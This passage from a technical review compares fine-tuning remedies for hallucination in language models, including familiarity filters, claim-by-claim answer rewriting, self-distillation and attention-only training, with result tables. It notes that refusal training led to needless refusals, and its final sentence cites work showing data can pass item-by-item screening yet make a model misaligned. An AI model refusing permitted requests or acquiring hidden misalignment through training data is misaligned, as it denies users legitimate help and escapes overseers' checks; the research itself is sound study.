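$$R_{\text{final}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(R_{\text{familiarity}} + R_{\text{quality}}\right)$$

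Suppose a student is asked about the Port Ellery lighthouse ten times and answers 1874 six times, 1880 three times and 1891 once. A training answer of 1874 has an F_res of 0.6, and one of 1891 has 0.1. If the student had learned the guidebook's misprint, the scores could be reversed, and NOVA would then rank the false date higher.

When there are fewer answers than dimensions, the determinant of Σ in the formula is zero, so a working version has to add a small constant to the matrix. The ratio ranks records sensibly only if F_ins is positive.

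Si and colleagues tuned LLaMA-3-8B on all of Alpaca-GPT4 and on selections of 5%.

| Training data | Correct claims in biographies | MT-Bench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| All records | 41.9% | 64.3 |
| 5%, chosen by three other methods that ignore familiarity | 46.7–47.2% | 65.0–66.2 |
| 5%, chosen by NOVA's quality rank alone | 43.7% | 65.2 |
| 5%, chosen by familiarity and quality | 50.5% | 64.6 |
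| 5%, chosen by familiarity alone | 55.6% | 48.6 |

NOVA raised accuracy by 8.6 points, while the methods that ignore familiarity raised it by about five. Part of the gain may therefore come from training on less data, which gives the student less time to learn unfamiliar facts. NOVA's advantage of about three points over those methods is better evidence that choosing familiar data helps. The NOVA student's biographies contained slightly more facts than those of the student trained on everything, so it did not become more accurate by saying less.

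The last row shows a risk of selecting only for familiarity. A student's ten attempts at an open-ended request, such as MT-Bench's travel blog post, will rarely mean the same thing. A filter that selects for agreement would tend to discard such records and keep questions with one stock answer. It could also remove useful factual questions. Gekhman and colleagues got the best results by training on facts that the student recalled only sometimes, which would score lower than facts it always recalled.

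### What to do with unfamiliar records

*Knowledge Verification to Nip Hallucination in the Bud* (Wan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared discarding records with two other options, using 70,000 records from the WizardLM dataset. For each record that called for knowledge, GPT-3.5 wrote a short reference text and three multiple-choice questions about it. The record counted as familiar only if the student answered all three correctly before tuning. A student that guessed would pass one test in 64, and a student with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly would fail 27% of the time.

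Wan and colleagues then discarded the unfamiliar records, added the reference text to their prompts, or replaced their answers with a refusal. GPT-4 judged the results on four sets of test requests. The table gives averages calculated from the paper's scores on the four sets, with helpfulness rated from 1 to 10.

| Treatment of unfamiliar records | Llama-2-7B: answers with hallucinations | Llama-2-7B: helpfulness | Pythia-7B: answers with hallucinations | Pythia-7B: helpfulness |
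|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 7.76 | 65.7% | 5.63 |
| Reference text added | 39.4% | 7.76 | 68.1% | 5.60 |
| Discarded | 38.1% | 7.77 | 62.0% | 5.74 |
| Replaced with refusals | 37.0% | 6.62 | 54.4% | 2.92 |

For Llama-2-7B, discarding the records worked almost as well as using refusals and did not reduce helpfulness. The refusal figures also make that method look better than it is, because they exclude every question the student declined. On TruthfulQA, Pythia-7B declined about 95% of the questions, and judging by the published percentages, its hallucination rate there was calculated from only five answers.

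Adding reference texts made Pythia slightly worse. About 30% of the data was unfamiliar to Pythia, more than for any other student, so it often trained with a reference text that it did not have at test time. GPT-3.5 wrote the texts from memory, which could also have introduced new errors.

### Rewriting answers claim by claim

All these filters keep or discard whole records, although an answer can contain both familiar and unfamiliar facts. In an example from Wan and colleagues, a user asks how to train GPT-2 in PyTorch with direct preference optimisation, a method that was new in 2023. A student model might have learned about GPT-2 and PyTorch but not the method. Discarding the record would remove the unfamiliar method, but also a useful demonstration of how to explain a programming task.

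In *Stick to What You Know* (2026), Becker, Kemmler and colleagues tried to keep the useful parts of human-written answers. They compared two ways of rewriting the answers, using 3,468 English requests and human answers from Open Assistant.

When a request calls for facts, Evidence Rewrite replaces the human answer with a model-written one. The student model, before tuning, writes an answer and expands it. A second model then checks each claim against Wikipedia and writes a new answer from the supported claims.

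Recall Rewrite keeps claims that the student can reliably regenerate. It starts from the human answer. A second model writes five questions about each claim that depends on knowledge, and the untuned student answers each question twice. The claim stays if at least two questions get a matching answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. In both methods, a refusal replaces the answer if too little of it is left.

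One human answer correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. Qwen 3 4B gave 27% in all ten of its answers, which is dark matter's share of the universe's total matter and energy. Recall Rewrite removed the 85% figure and kept the rest of the human answer. Overall, the method kept 79% of the claims that depended on knowledge and turned 302 answers into refusals.

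The researchers tested the tuned students on 500 biographies and on WildHalu, a set of 500 people, places and other things, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. They also tested two older methods. One was the first step of *FLAME*'s remedy, training on the student's own unchecked answers. The other, called UNIT_cut, removes claims from the human answers if the untuned student gives them a low probability. The false-claim counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

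| Training answers for Qwen 3 4B | WildHalu: true claims | WildHalu: false claims | Biographies: true claims | Biographies: false claims | Biographies refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 8,059 | 2,460 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 4 |
| Student's own answers | 7,882 | 2,920 | 5,066 | 9,830 | 6 |
| UNIT_cut | 8,111 | 1,880 | 5,043 | 6,140 | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 7,842 | 1,950 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 6 |
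| Recall Rewrite | 6,157 | 1,160 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 252 |

Recall Rewrite gave the highest share of true claims, 84% on WildHalu and 56% in biographies, compared with 77% and 36% for the human answers. But it removed many true claims. UNIT_cut avoided almost 2,900 false claims in biographies and lost only 18 true ones. On WildHalu, Recall Rewrite is better than UNIT_cut only if avoiding one false claim is worth losing at least 2.7 true ones. For biographies, where errors are far more common, that threshold is 0.6.

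Becker and colleagues also report a score that counts every refusal as a perfect answer. On this measure, Recall Rewrite raised the biography score from 34.1 to 76.4, but the biographies that the student wrote averaged about 52. In another run, with 100 refusals in the training data instead of 302, the student declined 66 biographies and its share of true claims fell to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT_cut's 45.1%. Most of Recall Rewrite's advantage on biographies therefore seems to come from its refusals.

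OLMo 3 7B showed a similar pattern, though Becker and colleagues did not try Evidence Rewrite on it. Compared with training on human answers, Recall Rewrite raised the share of true claims from 77.9% to 82.7% on WildHalu and from 37.3% to 47.3% in biographies. It also lowered the number of true claims in biographies from 5,347 to 3,730.

### Truth against familiarity

Evidence Rewrite starts from the student's answers and Recall Rewrite from human ones, so comparing the two does not fully separate the effect of truth from that of familiarity. Comparing Evidence Rewrite with the student's own unchecked answers is a fairer test of truth. Checking the claims raised the share of true ones in biographies from 34.0% to 42.3%, which suggests that truth matters even when the student wrote the claims itself. But a claim the student wrote once may have been a guess, so checking for truth also removes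 claims the student did not know.

Becker and colleagues tested the effect of familiarity more directly by varying the share of familiar claims in Recall Rewrite's answers. They used the same requests each time, with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals.

| Familiar share of the claims that depend on knowledge | True claims, WildHalu | True claims, biographies | Biographies refused |
|---|---|---|---|
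| 100% | 84.7% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 39.1% | 4 |

Familiar claims clearly produced a more accurate student, but data with half its claims unfamiliar was about as bad as data with no familiar ones. The refusals may explain this. All three students were trained on the same 302 refusals, but only the first student's data consistently paired unfamiliar facts with refusals. The other two were also trained on many answers that stated unfamiliar facts.

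This experiment did not control for whether the claims were true. The researchers did not fact-check the human answers, and claims that a student model cannot recall may be false more often than claims it can. The average number of claims per answer also fell, from 16.5 to 12.6, when more of the claims were unfamiliar.

### Side effects and cost

Recall Rewrite barely changed Qwen's general abilities. Qwen averaged 68.9 on tests of programming, mathematics, instruction following and TruthfulQA, compared with 69.8 after training on human answers. It lost three points on instruction following, entirely because it refused 30 of 541 requests, most of them for creative writing. It correctly declined to answer 66% of questions about invented concepts, compared with 44% after training on human answers, but more of its refusals were needless.

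TruthfulQA scores poorly reflected how well these remedies worked. Recall Rewrite raised the score by only 1.1 points. UNIT_cut and Evidence Rewrite lowered it by about two points, even though the students trained with them made far fewer false claims when they wrote their own answers.

The recall test also makes mistakes. One human answer stated that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596. The student gave the right year in nine of ten answers, but each question also asked for the city, and the student got the city wrong in three, so the claim was removed. About a fifth of the removed claims had no contradicting answers and failed because too few of the student's answers matched.

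Rewriting the whole dataset with a commercial model cost $44. At that rate, a million requests would cost about $12,700, not counting the cost of generating the student's own answers. The student generated about 400,000 answers for this small dataset.

### Consistent style

Rewriting can also help by making the answers more alike in style. In the last experiment, one model rewrote every version of the data, so style is unlikely to explain the difference there, but it could affect comparisons with the original human answers. Li, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, measured two parts of style, which are linguistic form (such as sentence length, punctuation and bullet points) and how surprising an answer is for its instruction. For a question about sorting algorithms, for example, people's suggestions vary more than GPT-3.5's, which are usually standard methods.

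The researchers collected human answers, had chat models reword them, and had the same models answer the instructions directly. They trained CodeLlama-7B on coding answers and Llama-3-8B on answers to general requests. GPT-4 rated the correctness of 100 training answers of each kind. Coding scores are the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt, and the win rate is how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4's.

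| Training answers | Correctness, coding | Coding score | Correctness, general | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.70 | 26.56 | 4.14 | 1.93 |
| Human, reworded by GPT-3.5 | 3.70 | 29.82 | 4.00 | 3.64 |
| Direct, GPT-3.5 | 3.45 | 31.00 | 4.16 | 5.67 |
| Direct, Llama-2-70B | 2.71 | 30.89 | 4.22 | 6.25 |
| Direct, Llama-2-13B | 1.70 | 26.42 | 3.48 | 6.22 |

Rewording alone improved the coding score by three points. Answers written directly by Llama-2-70B improved it more, although GPT-4 rated them much less correct than the human ones, which supports the view that form can outweigh some errors. But Llama-2-13B's answers were even worse, and their consistent style did not improve the coding score. On general requests, the same model's less correct answers more than tripled the win rate, but win rate measures preference and could have missed false claims.

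Li and colleagues used these results to train a model that ranks answers. They trained it to score direct answers above reworded ones and reworded ones above human ones, but only when both answers in a pair pass a quality threshold. On coding and open-ended questions, language models trained on the selected 0.7–25% of a dataset matched or beat those trained on all of it. The rankings may also favour familiar facts, because an unfamiliar fact makes an answer more surprising, but *SCAR* did not test for hallucination.

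### Self-distillation

A developer may want the student to learn new facts, such as a company's current prices, in which case filtering them out defeats the purpose. For this, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan and colleagues) proposes self-distillation. The student first trains for one pass on familiar facts, to learn the format. The researchers save a frozen copy of it, then continue training on all the data with a penalty for moving away from the copy's predictions:

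$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{\tau^2}{|M|}\sum_{j\in M}\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p^{\text{copy}}_{j,\tau}\,\|\,p^{\theta}_{j,\tau}\right)$$

L_task is the ordinary loss, and M is the set of token positions. At each position j, the penalty compares the copy's probabilities for the next token with the student's. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p ln(p/q) over all tokens, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. A temperature τ below 1 sharpens both sets, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Kaplan and colleagues used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

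Suppose the training answer places the invented town of Bergadena in Greece, and the frozen copy gives Greece a probability of 0.02. Ordinary training keeps pushing that probability towards 1. With λ and τ both set to 1, the combined loss is lowest when the probability is 0.51, halfway between the training answer's 1 and the copy's 0.02. Greece is then the student's most probable answer, so the student has learned the fact, and the smaller push towards Greece could have less effect on its answers about Milan.

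In the main experiment, half the training facts were familiar and half unfamiliar. Self-distillation cut the drop in accuracy on other known facts from about 15 points to about 2. The student still learned nearly as many new facts, with a gap of less than 1.5 points.

Penalising changes to the student's parameters worked less well than self-distillation. Kaplan and colleagues tried several such methods and LoRA, which left students with 78–84% accuracy on the old facts, compared with 91% for self-distillation. Two models can have similar parameters but give different answers, and self-distillation restricts the answers directly.

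### Training only the attention layers

If the student does not need to learn new facts, developers can freeze the feed-forward layers, which store facts, and train only the attention layers. Kaplan and colleagues compared this with other choices.

| Layers trained | New facts learned | Familiar training facts | Other known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
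| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| All, with no unfamiliar facts in the data | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers had almost the same effect on old facts as removing the unfamiliar records, and did not require identifying those records. But the student learned the question format slightly less well.

The researchers then tried both methods on 15,000 ordinary Alpaca records with Qwen 2.5-1.5B. The preference score is the share of AlpacaEval comparisons in which a judge model chose the student's answer.

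| Configuration | Preference score | Accuracy on known facts at the end | Change from the highest accuracy in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 38.8% | 82.0% | – |
| Ordinary tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% | −7.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | −1.7 points |
| Attention only | 47.2% | 86.0% | −0.9 points |

Both methods protected known facts on realistic data, and self-distillation did so without lowering the preference score. Its lead of 1.8 points over ordinary tuning is small enough to be chance. The preference scores are from the fourth pass and the accuracy figures are from the end of training, so no row describes a single finished model. Neither measure shows whether the student invents answers to questions it could never answer.

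### The same records under each remedy

The next table shows the treatment for each group of the 1,000 invented records described earlier, assuming that every check works perfectly and each answer contains one fact.

| Remedy | True and familiar (550) | True but unfamiliar (300) | False but familiar (50) | False and unfamiliar (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter by truth | Keep | Keep | Remove | Remove |
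| Filter by familiarity | Keep | Remove | Keep | Remove |
| Refusals for unfamiliar facts | Keep | Replace with a refusal | Keep | Replace with a refusal |
| Evidence Rewrite | Use the student's version | Usually replace with a refusal | Replace with a refusal | Use the student's answer if it is right, otherwise a refusal |
| Recall Rewrite | Keep | Replace with a refusal | Keep | Replace with a refusal |
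| Self-distillation | Train as usual | Learn the fact with less forgetting | Reinforce the error | Learn the error with less forgetting |
| Attention-only training | Train as usual | Learn almost nothing new | Reinforce the error | Learn almost nothing new |

Only the two remedies that check facts remove the 50 familiar errors. Self-distillation has the opposite weakness to a familiarity filter, since it preserves the student's ability to learn new facts but does not help it reject false ones. *SCAR* has no row in the table because it selects for consistent style, which does not depend on whether an answer is true or familiar.

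Filtering by truth and then using self-distillation would let the student learn the 300 new facts, avoid all 150 errors and forget little. But the student would still practise answering questions it could not answer before, so it might guess more. A developer who mainly wants to limit guessing could use Recall Rewrite and check the remaining claims against sources, but the student would then not learn the 300 new facts. None of these papers tests either combination.

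Even a perfect check of each record might not be enough. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass item-by-item screening and still make a model misaligned.
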